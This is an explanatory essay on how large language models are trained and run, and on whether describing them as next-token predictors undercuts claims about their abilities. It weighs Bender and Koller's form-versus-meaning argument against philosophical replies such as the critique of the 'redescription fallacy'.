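# Whether "It Only Predicts the Next Word" Is a Reason to Dismiss Claims About What AI Can Do

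## How language models are trained and what they do when they run

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a large set of examples, instead of writing the rules it follows. Products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use LLMs, and people disagree about how much the way these models work should count in judging claims about what they can do.

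In a typical exchange from 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* about using Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she typed that a screenshot of the error message was on her desktop. The tool found the screenshot, diagnosed the fault and changed the code, and the game then ran. A reader replied that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors", and that her objection came down to how the product felt to use.

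The reader could be right that the system only predicts the next word, and the game could still work. The question is whether even a correct description of the mechanism is a reason to reject a claim about ability. Some people think a system that only predicts words cannot write software or make discoveries, whatever it appears to do. Others reply that a verified result outweighs any description of how the system arrived at it. A third group accepts that the mechanism refutes no result, but uses it to predict where a system will fail. Judging between these views requires knowing what "predicts" refers to.

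### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The pieces need not mean anything on their own. The model converts each number into a vector, a list of values that training can adjust, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "bat" is different if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text.

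At the end, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. A function called softmax turns these scores into a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so every value is positive and the total is 1. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", where a model might give "be" the highest probability.

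In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model on existing text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Nobody has to label this text, because it already contains the next token to compare each prediction with. The training objective is to minimize a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 nats when p is 0.9, 1.39 when p is 0.25, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its layers, by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

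In pretraining, the "correct" token is the one that appears in the text, which may be false. Suppose a popular wrong answer follows a certain question three times in four, and the right answer follows it once in four. If a model gives the wrong answer probability q and the right one 1 − q, its average loss is −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.75, where it is about 0.56 nats. It is 0.69 for an even split and about 3.46 for a model that puts 99 per cent on the right answer. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the frequencies in its text, including the errors. Real documents also contain other cues, such as whether the question appears in a textbook or on a forum, and a model lowers its loss by using them.

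### From probabilities to a text

A trained model computes one distribution at a time. To generate text, a surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The program could take the most probable token every time, but more often it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. For example, if three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 by squaring the values and rescaling them to sum to 1.

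A language model generates one token per step, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 steps. The weights stay the same throughout, but each new token is added to the input for the next step. A token drawn early can therefore affect the rest of the answer. If the answer opens with "No", for example, the model computes probabilities for text that comes after a "No". A model can also write out intermediate steps of a calculation and use them as input for later ones.

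### Post-training

Pretraining yields a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Piper tried an old one, OpenAI's GPT-2. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of a passage and continued with text about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is a very weak model, so her comparison with current products doesn't separate the effect of size from that of later training. Size does matter, as Keller and Eisenmann note that models trained with this objective on large quantities of text turned out to solve a vast range of tasks. Even so, Millière and Buckner describe base models in general as good at plausible continuation but unreliable at following instructions.

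Post-training covers all changes developers make to the model's weights after pretraining. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is usually the same −log p, computed on the response tokens. Instruction tuning therefore still rewards matching existing text, but that text now consists of requests followed by fitting answers, and a model trained on it answers a request for verse with verse.

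Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model without a reference text. The model generates its own responses to a prompt, human raters rank or label them, and training raises the probability of the kinds of responses the raters preferred. Since people cannot rate millions of responses, developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, and its prediction serves as the reward, a single number for a whole response. A response that nobody has written before can therefore receive a higher reward than a word-for-word copy of a popular web page. Millière and Buckner name helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the norms developers aim for in this step, but the procedure measures approval, and raters can approve of an incorrect response.

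For some tasks, a program can check the model's answers instead of a rater. Developers give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests. The model generates an attempt, often after many intermediate "reasoning" tokens, and the checker assigns a reward of, say, 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The reward depends only on whether the answer passes, not on whether the steps resemble anything in a book. Keller and Eisenmann report that such reasoning tokens improve performance on tasks involving logic and relational reasoning.

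On the question with the popular wrong answer, a model fresh from pretraining would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.75 and the right one 0.25. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average reward equals the probability of the right answer, and training can push that probability from 0.25 towards 1. This objective no longer depends on how often each answer appears in the text. Those frequencies still set the starting point, which matters because a model must sometimes produce the right answer before training can reinforce it. That happens about once in four attempts here, but would practically never happen if the probability were one in a billion. Developers also often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier probabilities, which preserves some of the original text's influence.

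### Agents

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model's input lists the tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. When the model produces tokens that form a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the input. The model runs again on the longer input and produces either another command or a final message to the user. In Piper's case, the commands would have included listing the files on the desktop, opening the newest screenshot and changing the game's code. In another window, the same agent downloaded and installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes.

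A computer carries out the commands the model writes, so the model's tokens have effects outside the conversation. The output of those commands is added to the model's input, including text that didn't exist before the run. For example, if an agent changes a program and the program then produces an error message, the model's next tokens depend on that message. If the first repair fails, the model can use the output from the failed run in a second attempt.

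An agent can gather only so much in this way. Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, points out that the model's weights are frozen once training ends. Whatever an agent finds out while working has to fit in the context window, the tokens the model can take in at once, or in notes that the program feeds back later. The context windows of leading models have stayed at around one million tokens for the last couple of years. Lee therefore doubts that agents built on today's models can learn from experiments as richly as human scientists do, though he also thinks Claude Code is revolutionizing programming.

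### What "next-token predictor" can mean

The phrase can refer to the objective of pretraining, to the form of the output, or to the procedure inside the model.

The phrase "it only predicts the next word" accurately describes pretraining. It also fits the usual form of instruction tuning, where the model still learns to match the tokens of a given response. It does not fit reinforcement learning on ratings or checked answers, so it is an incomplete account of how developers train current systems. Critics and defenders of the phrase publicly disagree about whether that makes it false.

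Next-word prediction still describes the output of current chatbots and of the agents that developers build on the same models. After post-training, the model still ends each step with a probability distribution over tokens, and a program selects one. Piper's reader was right about this, and right that fine-tuning shifts the distribution. After reinforcement learning, however, "predict" is a looser description, because the probabilities are the chances that the system will write each token rather than estimates of how an existing document continues. Piper observes that a current model can, on request, produce grammatical English that is surprising in its context. Those words would be improbable in ordinary prose, but a request for something odd makes them probable.

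Generating text one token at a time does not rule out any particular text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Any distribution over texts can therefore be written in this form, including one that puts nearly all its weight on correct proofs, though this does not show that a real model can compute such a distribution. Generating token by token does constrain the model in practice, because it performs a limited amount of computation for each token and, in ordinary generation, cannot take back a token, only add a correction after it.

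The phrase "it only predicts the next word" names the result of a model's computation but gives very little information about the steps. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the case with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person working through a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The comparison makes it plausible that a training objective and the procedure it produces can differ, but researchers have to examine a given model's internal computation to establish what procedure it uses.

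Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that language models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because their pretraining minimised prediction error. In their view, people who draw this inference overlook later training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what it does. They write that the objective plausibly constrains what a model can learn, and that mathematicians can prove that certain architectures cannot solve some problems. But they argue that such considerations often don't settle what a trained model can do, and that one must then study the model itself.

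### Practical capability claims

A practical capability claim states that a system completes a specified kind of task at a specified rate under specified conditions. Piper's report describes a task, repairing a fault in a modified game, and some conditions: the system had access to her files and a screenshot of the error, and a person tested the repair by playing. It gives no rate, and one success shows little more than that the rate is above zero. OpenAI (2026) likewise reported a single success at one task when it announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns distances between points in a plane.

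The reader who called Claude a next-token predictor also offered practical evidence. Using Anthropic's model through a different tool, aider, the reader asked for a major new feature in a software project and lost at least as much time to subtle bugs as the model had saved. Unlike the remark about tokens, this report is evidence about the model's ability. It is compatible with Piper's report because the tools and tasks differed. A count of successes across fifty comparable tasks would be better evidence than both anecdotes.

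In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician writes that an LLM "at its core is just predicting what text will come next", and will not trust one to provide a proof that the writer cannot verify. In the writer's experience, chatbot arguments tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge, and every model the writer asked made the same mistake about a point in higher category theory. The writer treats next-word prediction as a reason to check a proof, which leaves room for accepting one that passes.

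Claims about what language models understand need different evidence from claims about what they can do. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) grants that language models "certainly do things" but denies that they are intelligent, by which he means roughly that they lack an inner state that makes discernment possible. Someone could accept this and still expect Claude to repair the game. People sometimes use one kind of claim to answer the other. Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that language models do not and cannot understand anything, and according to Piper, he has kept promoting the article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will transform employment in the short term. AI's effect on employment depends on which tasks the systems complete, how reliably and at what cost. A lack of understanding would rule out an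 effect on jobs only if those tasks required understanding and systems without it failed at them.

Testing that premise requires distinguishing performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is what its internal procedures would allow it to do. Millière and Buckner treat success on a task as evidence of competence that can be overturned, because the test items may have been in the training text or may contain a superficial cue to the right answer. Failure doesn't prove a lack of competence either, since it can come from a condition unrelated to the ability being tested.

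## The case that a word predictor cannot have the abilities claimed for it

People who dismiss a capability claim with "it only predicts the next word" rarely explain why predicting words should stop a system from doing anything else. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered an explanation in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Bender also co-wrote several of the best-known later statements of the case.

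### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish the form of language from its meaning. Form is the observable part, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, what a speaker wants to get across by using e. The intent behind "Open the window!", for instance, concerns a window in the world that speaker and listener share. An intent can also concern an abstract world, such as a bank account or a computer's file system. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i.

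Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning even in principle, and that more text would not help. They borrow a comparison from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad: someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition consists of more Chinese words.

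They also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in English-speaking homes learned Mandarin sound distinctions from brief contact with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin broadcasts. But television shows pictures along with speech, so these findings are better evidence that infants need interaction than of what a machine could extract from trillions of words.

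Some defenders of language models reply that Deafblind people form concepts without sight or hearing. Bender and Katz (2026) reject the comparison because they find it dehumanizing and because nobody has shown that a language model has an inner life or relationships as a person does. The comparison also fails on narrower grounds, because Deafblind people learn language through touch and with other people, and so have more than form to learn from.

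### The octopus

In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They chat using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, connected by an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time learns to predict B's replies very accurately. O also notices that certain words occur in similar contexts and can often replace one another. But if someone showed O a coconut and a nail, O could not tell which object was called "coconut" and which was called "nail".

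Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. While A writes about her day, O can probably pass for B. Such messages are mainly social, and a reply only has to fit the conversation. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and cannot try the design. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied.

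Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that O would fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting words with real objects, as well as reasoning and creative thinking. They add that A would notice the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus, O, that learns language only by listening to messages between two people. They don't think O would do better after listening for longer. People constantly have new things to say as their circumstances change, so they argue that O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that O must either grasp meaning or store replies. O might instead learn, from text alone, a procedure for working out fitting replies to messages it has never seen. Finding out whether language models learn such procedures requires experiments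 on the models.

### What GPT-2 answered, and what later models answer

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, the OpenAI base model that Piper also tried, on A's emergency. They gave it a plea from someone with a bear behind them and only sticks to hand, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Since GPT-2 continues text, they then rewrote the plea as a story in which a survivalist starts to give advice, and printed the first five completions. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and in another, strapping the sticks to one's chest. None of the five would have helped A. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 had learned which words occur near "bear" and "sticks" but could not relate those words to anything real.

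In their 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that has only learned to predict text.

These failures fit Bender and Koller's explanation, but GPT-2 may also have failed simply because it was a weak model. A current chatbot answers "eight", as any user can check, and gives relevant advice about the bear. But chatbots have gone through post-training, so their answers do not test a claim about pure text prediction. Larger base models do, and Keller and Eisenmann observe that models trained to predict text came to solve a vast range of tasks, given enough text. This is evidence against a prediction that no such model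 would manage a simple sum.

Piper's request to Claude Code, which she described in The Argument, is closer to the plea for help with the bear than to small talk. The fault was new, and her words referred to a particular file on a particular desktop, so her intent was about one of the abstract worlds Bender and Koller mention. Claude Code fixed the fault, but unlike the octopus O, it could issue commands and read the results.

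### Systems the argument does not cover

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. They write that their argument does not apply to a model that also learns from reading-comprehension datasets, because these specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. Such a model might learn some aspects of meaning. The same is true of a model trained on text with photographs attached, to the extent that the photographs represent what speakers intended.

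By this standard, much post-training falls outside the argument. For example, a reward for code that passes tests carries information about what the program does when it runs, which is not stated in the program's text.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then asking it to execute a program and give the output. They admit that this looks unfair, but say that is their point, because the code does not include the information needed to run it.

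Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what other code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition is open to dispute. If a test states that a function called "add" should return 8 when given 3 and 5, a model that predicts the 8 by adding has a lower loss than one that guesses, whether or not anyone told it what a unit test is. The training objective therefore rewards learning part of what the code means, though that doesn't establish how much a given model learns.

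### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probability and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and the parrot stands for speech without understanding. The paper's wider subject is the dangers of building ever larger models.

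The systems under discussion were BERT and its variants, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Switch-C, which researchers adapted to specific tasks by fine-tuning. ChatGPT did not yet exist. Piper therefore argues that the phrase described the text predictors of its day and misleads people about current products. Others now use it as a general label for language models of any date.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the "stochastic parrot" critique is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. People use the phrase in at least two ways. One is to claim that a model only reassembles passages from its training text, and a correct solution that appears nowhere in that text would count against this. Another is to claim that nobody is trying to communicate anything with the words. No output could count against that, because the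 same sentence can occur with or without an intent to communicate.

### Versions for a general audience

Piper attacks the version in Harper's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (The Atlantic, 2025). Harper calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and not by thinking. He also denies that they are emotionally intelligent, or smart in a recognizably human sense. He was criticizing technology executives who credit the systems with human intelligence or emotions, and how the systems work is at least relevant to that dispute. But when he describes their use of probability, he does not name a task that a system would fail.

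In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and former Google researcher, are more concerned with what companies sell. They call "AI" a marketing term that covers several unrelated kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying inputs, recommending products, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. In their view, companies use the label when they profit from people believing that a product can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Grouping the products together makes each seem cleverer, since a buyer may suppose that the same intelligence sharpens photographs, answers questions and decides who receives benefits.

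They approve of well-tested machine-learning tools with a narrow purpose, such as spell-checkers that flag a real word in the wrong place and software that shows radiologists which parts of an X-ray need the closest look. They object to selling text generators as substitutes for doctors, therapists, teachers and lawyers. Their claim that some work intrinsically requires a human is stronger than their complaint about poor testing, and harder to check. A fair test would need a list of such work drawn up before the systems attempted it.

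### Reasons that need no theory of meaning

Someone who finds Bender and Koller's definition of meaning too strict can still doubt what people report about AI. One reason goes back to ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes its rules. Some swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others responded to a keyword, so if the user typed "everybody", the program could ask who in particular they had in mind. Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's remarks into questions, because that kind of conversation requires hardly any knowledge of the world.

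People formed attachments to ELIZA even when they knew it was a program. The tendency to read a mind into fluent text is now called the ELIZA effect. A shows the same tendency in the octopus story when she takes a stock phrase for B's opinion of her catapult. The effect is a good reason to distrust the impressions people form when talking to a chatbot. It matters less when success does not depend on anyone's reading of the text, as when a game that used to crash runs after a repair.

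A model's success may also come from its training text. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models with print and internet search, which give people access to information that others have accumulated. A good answer may then be the work of whoever first wrote it down. The reader who disputed Piper's account similarly suspected that Claude would seem impressive on a trivial program of a kind "well-represented in its training data".

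Superficial cues can also make a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Bender and Koller cite BERT, a Google model that scored remarkably well on a test of understanding arguments. Its accuracy fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, which stopped certain words from giving away the right answer. Cues and recall explain some successes, and researchers have to alter the problems to find out which ones.

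The money invested in AI is a further reason for doubt, because a company that can raise large sums has an incentive to exaggerate. Bender and Hanna report that Microsoft announced plans in January 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and that AI and machine learning companies received $27.1 billion in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of that quarter's venture capital. This incentive makes a company's own report weaker evidence than an outsider's test, but it does not show that any particular report is false.

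### What defenders say now

In her 2026 article, Bender argues that claims about the "capabilities" of language models extrapolate from scores on specific, finite sets of test questions. She writes that those claims "remain unsupported" without a theory of how the system produces better-than-chance answers. Her alternative explanation is that the system models which word forms tend to follow which, and the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning.

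This version puts the burden of proof on those who claim an ability. Bender asks for an account of the mechanism before she will accept a success as evidence of an ability, but she does not argue that the mechanism makes the model fail. Her demand is reasonable when someone infers "reasoning" in general from a test score. It is a much weaker objection to a practical claim that a model can do more tasks of the kind already tested.

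Other defenders say the mechanism is no mystery. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* points to a working language model that the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote in 200 lines of Python, and says the big companies' models differ from it only in scale and efficiency. The 200 lines specify how to train and run a model, but they don't contain the weights that determine how a large model responds to a request. Models that differ in scale can also differ in ability. For example, a bigger model can do the sum that GPT-2 got wrong.

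Recent defenders also differ in how much they deny. First Things' *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing* complains of hype that credits AI with "capabilities and reliability that it will never have". *In defense of stochastic parrots* keeps the label but grants in its subtitle that language models are useful, "and that's the problem". Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* steps back from the parrot metaphor for agents and prefers "stochastic flocks", a term its writer adopted after seeing an Anthropic diagram of how Claude Code's agents work.

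### The argument in numbered steps

No single author gives the whole of the "just prediction" argument in this form, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. A language model learns only to predict tokens, so it learns only from the form of text.
2. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn what words mean.
3. Therefore a language model does not grasp what words mean.
4. Writing software for a new purpose, making discoveries and acting in unfamiliar situations all require a grasp of meaning.
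5. Therefore a language model cannot do these things.
6. Apparent successes come from readers who supply the meaning, from recall of training text, or from sellers who exaggerate.

Anyone who stops at step 3 has denied that a word predictor understands, but has not made a claim about what it can do. Versions of the argument differ in how strong their claims are and in whether they lead to predictions that a test could refute.

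| Version | Denies understanding | Denies ability | Prediction a test could refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Yes, for models that learn from form alone | Partly: small talk is possible, help with new problems is not | Yes: such a model cannot do simple sums or execute Java |
| Bender and colleagues | Yes | Only if the phrase means reassembling old text | Only on that reading |
| Harper in The Atlantic | Yes | Not directly | None |
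| Bender and Hanna | Yes | Yes, for work that requires human judgment | Only with a list of such work fixed in advance |
| Bender in 2026 | Treats claims of reasoning as unsupported | No, asks for a theory first | None |
| First Things | Yes | Yes, permanently | Only once someone names the capability |

Step 4 moves the argument from understanding to ability, and Bender and Koller saw that it could fail for a given task. In 2018, researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, using only a language-modeling objective and no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that form does not yield meaning. They also saw that the result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who accepts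 that interpretation can still deny that the system understands either language, but can no longer use the denial to predict that it will translate badly.

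## The case that results outweigh the description of the mechanism

People who defend capability claims often accept that language models predict tokens but deny that this is a reason to expect them to fail. They think people can learn more about a system's abilities by checking its finished work than by knowing only how it produces text. Many of their arguments come from philosophers and psychologists debating whether language models have beliefs, understanding or other mental states. Some of these arguments are stronger when the question is whether a model can repair a game or prove a theorem.

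### Explaining a success away

If a teacher learns that a student copied a good essay, the essay is still good, but it is no longer evidence that the student can write. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine arguments that similarly deny that a language model's successes are evidence of its abilities. They call these arguments etiological because the arguments appeal to causal history, meaning how developers trained the model or how it computed a particular output.

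Such an argument can claim that a mental capacity isn't needed to explain a behavior, because how the behavior came about already explains it. It can also make the stronger claim that how the behavior came about rules the capacity out. Either claim can be based on the model's training or on its mechanism, so there are four kinds of argument. Each has a counterpart in disputes about practical ability.

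| Kind of argument | Example about minds | Counterpart about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes the capacity superfluous | A model reports conscious experiences because its training text contains many such reports | A model passes a law exam because its training text contains many exam answers |
| Training excludes the capacity | Understanding comes only from talking with people and working out what they mean, which a model has not done | Only someone who has worked on real software can write it |
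| Mechanism makes the capacity superfluous | A model's statements are successful token predictions, so there is no need to suppose it has beliefs | A working program is a successful token prediction, so there is no need to suppose the model can program |
| Mechanism excludes the capacity | A model multiplies matrices and has no body, and only a system with a body can feel pain | A system that writes one token at a time cannot plan a long proof |

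To rule out a capacity, someone needs a premise about what it requires, and Grzankowski and colleagues think such premises are hard to establish. For example, Bender and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't take account of what its readers are thinking, because its training didn't involve communicating with anyone. But a model might learn to represent what people think and want while learning to predict their words, especially when developers also train it on a reward that estimates people's preferences. Cognitive scientists still dispute other premises, such as the claim that consciousness requires a body.

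When the capacity is a practical ability, a success can refute the premise that the system lacks something the ability requires. If a system that writes one token at a time produces a long, correct and new proof, then either it planned the proof or long proofs don't require planning, and the exclusion argument fails in both cases. By contrast, nobody can observe directly whether a model feels pain, so someone who thinks pain requires a body can keep that view whatever the model does.

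An argument that a capacity is superfluous has to meet two conditions. The first, "Competition", is that accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the explanation that appeals to the capacity. The second, "Better Explanation", is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two. The case of the copied essay meets both conditions. If the student copied the essay, the student did not compose it, and copying best explains why it is identical to an older text on the internet.

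"It predicts tokens" often fails the Competition condition. A neuroscientist could in principle explain a programmer's typing by nerve cell activity, and a colleague could explain it by saying the programmer knows Python. Most people accept both explanations. Some philosophers think the nerve cells leave nothing for mental states to cause, but that reasoning would debunk human abilities too. Anyone who applies it only to machines has to say why the two explanations conflict in machines but not in people.

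Training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule out its learning arithmetic or logic, because next-token prediction covers many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic task. Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn logic from such examples, but nothing about the training objective prevents it from doing so.

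Memorization does meet the Competition condition. If the answer was in the training text and the model recalled it, the model did not work it out. Someone who suspects this needs evidence about that particular answer, which a general description of how language models work doesn't provide.

### Why "it predicts tokens" is a poor forecast

Debunking explanations usually appeal because they are simple. If token prediction accounts for the output, there seems to be no reason to suppose anything more. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and that these explanations differ in how much they help us predict what a model will do next.

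In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give to children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Suppose a language model answers correctly. One explanation is that the model can work out what other people believe. If so, it should also pass other tests of that ability, and failing them would be evidence against the explanation. "It predicted the next token" would have been just as true if the model had answered incorrectly, so it doesn't explain why the model got the answer right.

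Tomer Ullman found in 2023 that models can fail when a researcher changes small details of a test. Someone could object that token prediction does lead us to expect such failures. Grzankowski and colleagues, who cite Ullman's work, answer that the expectation comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns.

Suppose two models both answer 85 to "37 + 48 =". One has memorized the sums in its training text, and the other has learned to add digits and carry. Both assign probabilities to tokens, and both were trained to minimize the same loss. On "5,318 + 2,794 =", which appeared in neither model's training text, the first will probably fail and the second will answer 8,112. "It predicts tokens" is true of both models, so it is not enough to predict which one will get the new sum right.

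Grzankowski and colleagues have a good reply to the bare phrase "it only predicts the next word," but they would be overstating their case if they meant that no account of training can predict behavior. A fuller description, including what the training text contained and how often, does allow some forecasts. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that describing language models as pattern matchers is incomplete, yet accepts that the training objective explains some of their failures, such as a tendency to produce a probable continuation rather than an accurate one.

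### Where to stop describing

A language model can be described even more basically than as a token predictor, since the computer is only doing arithmetic on arrays of numbers. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why nobody says "just a number cruncher". They answer that developers adjust those numbers so that the model predicts tokens, which makes it a token predictor as well. But developers then adjust the numbers again so that the model answers questions, gives advice and makes jokes, which by the same reasoning makes it more than a token predictor.

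Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children started playing with it, and the manufacturer turned it into a toy by adding colors and molds. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues call it "just a water displacer". They think post-training makes language models more like Play-Doh.

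WD-40 is the more useful example for a question about ability, because the three philosophers agree that it lubricates well. It quiets a squeaky hinge whether or not its makers designed it for hinges. "It is just a water displacer" can therefore be true of a product that is also a good lubricant. Likewise, a base model might be able to do arithmetic even though nobody trained it specifically for that.

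They also argue that saying a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the baseball model is good at naming the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s, and it is not much help with baking. Explaining the difference requires saying what each model has learned.

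Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the dispute over next-word prediction with one in biology. Supporters of the "gene's-eye view", which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized, hold that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that genes have to work together in a genome, and that an organism's development also depends on its environment. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and so affect which replicators spread. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that a model likewise assembles sentences out of tokens, but can produce a sensible answer only if it has learned how tokens relate to one another across a long text. The analogy clarifies their point but doesn't prove it, since researchers still need to find out what a given model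 has learned.

Someone can accept that an LLM only predicts the next word and still accept claims about what it can do. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as an example of the view they oppose. Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about LLMs, and finds it noteworthy that prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

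Kelly frames the problem using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Researchers know that language models learn to predict tokens, and they know the hardware, but they understand much less about the procedure. Kelly compares describing a language model as a next-word predictor to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river carved one landscape and not another.

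In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of dismissal the "Just an X" fallacy. They recommend starting from what a model visibly does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and they conclude that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions. The claim that a model can repair a game doesn't depend on that conclusion, and someone who rejects the conclusion can still follow their advice to look at behavior first.

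### "Justaism"

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) use the term "Justaism", borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for claims that a model is "just" something simple. They object that people who make these claims often don't say which essential capacity the model lacks, or show that it lacks it.

One form of the dismissal is that a model is "just a next-token predictor". Hussain and colleagues reply that humans would then be "just next-child producers", because evolution shaped them to pass on their genes. They use the comparison to show that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, not as a serious description of people. Writing in 2025, they also note that developers train most models in further ways, although pretraining still took the vast majority of the data and computing power.

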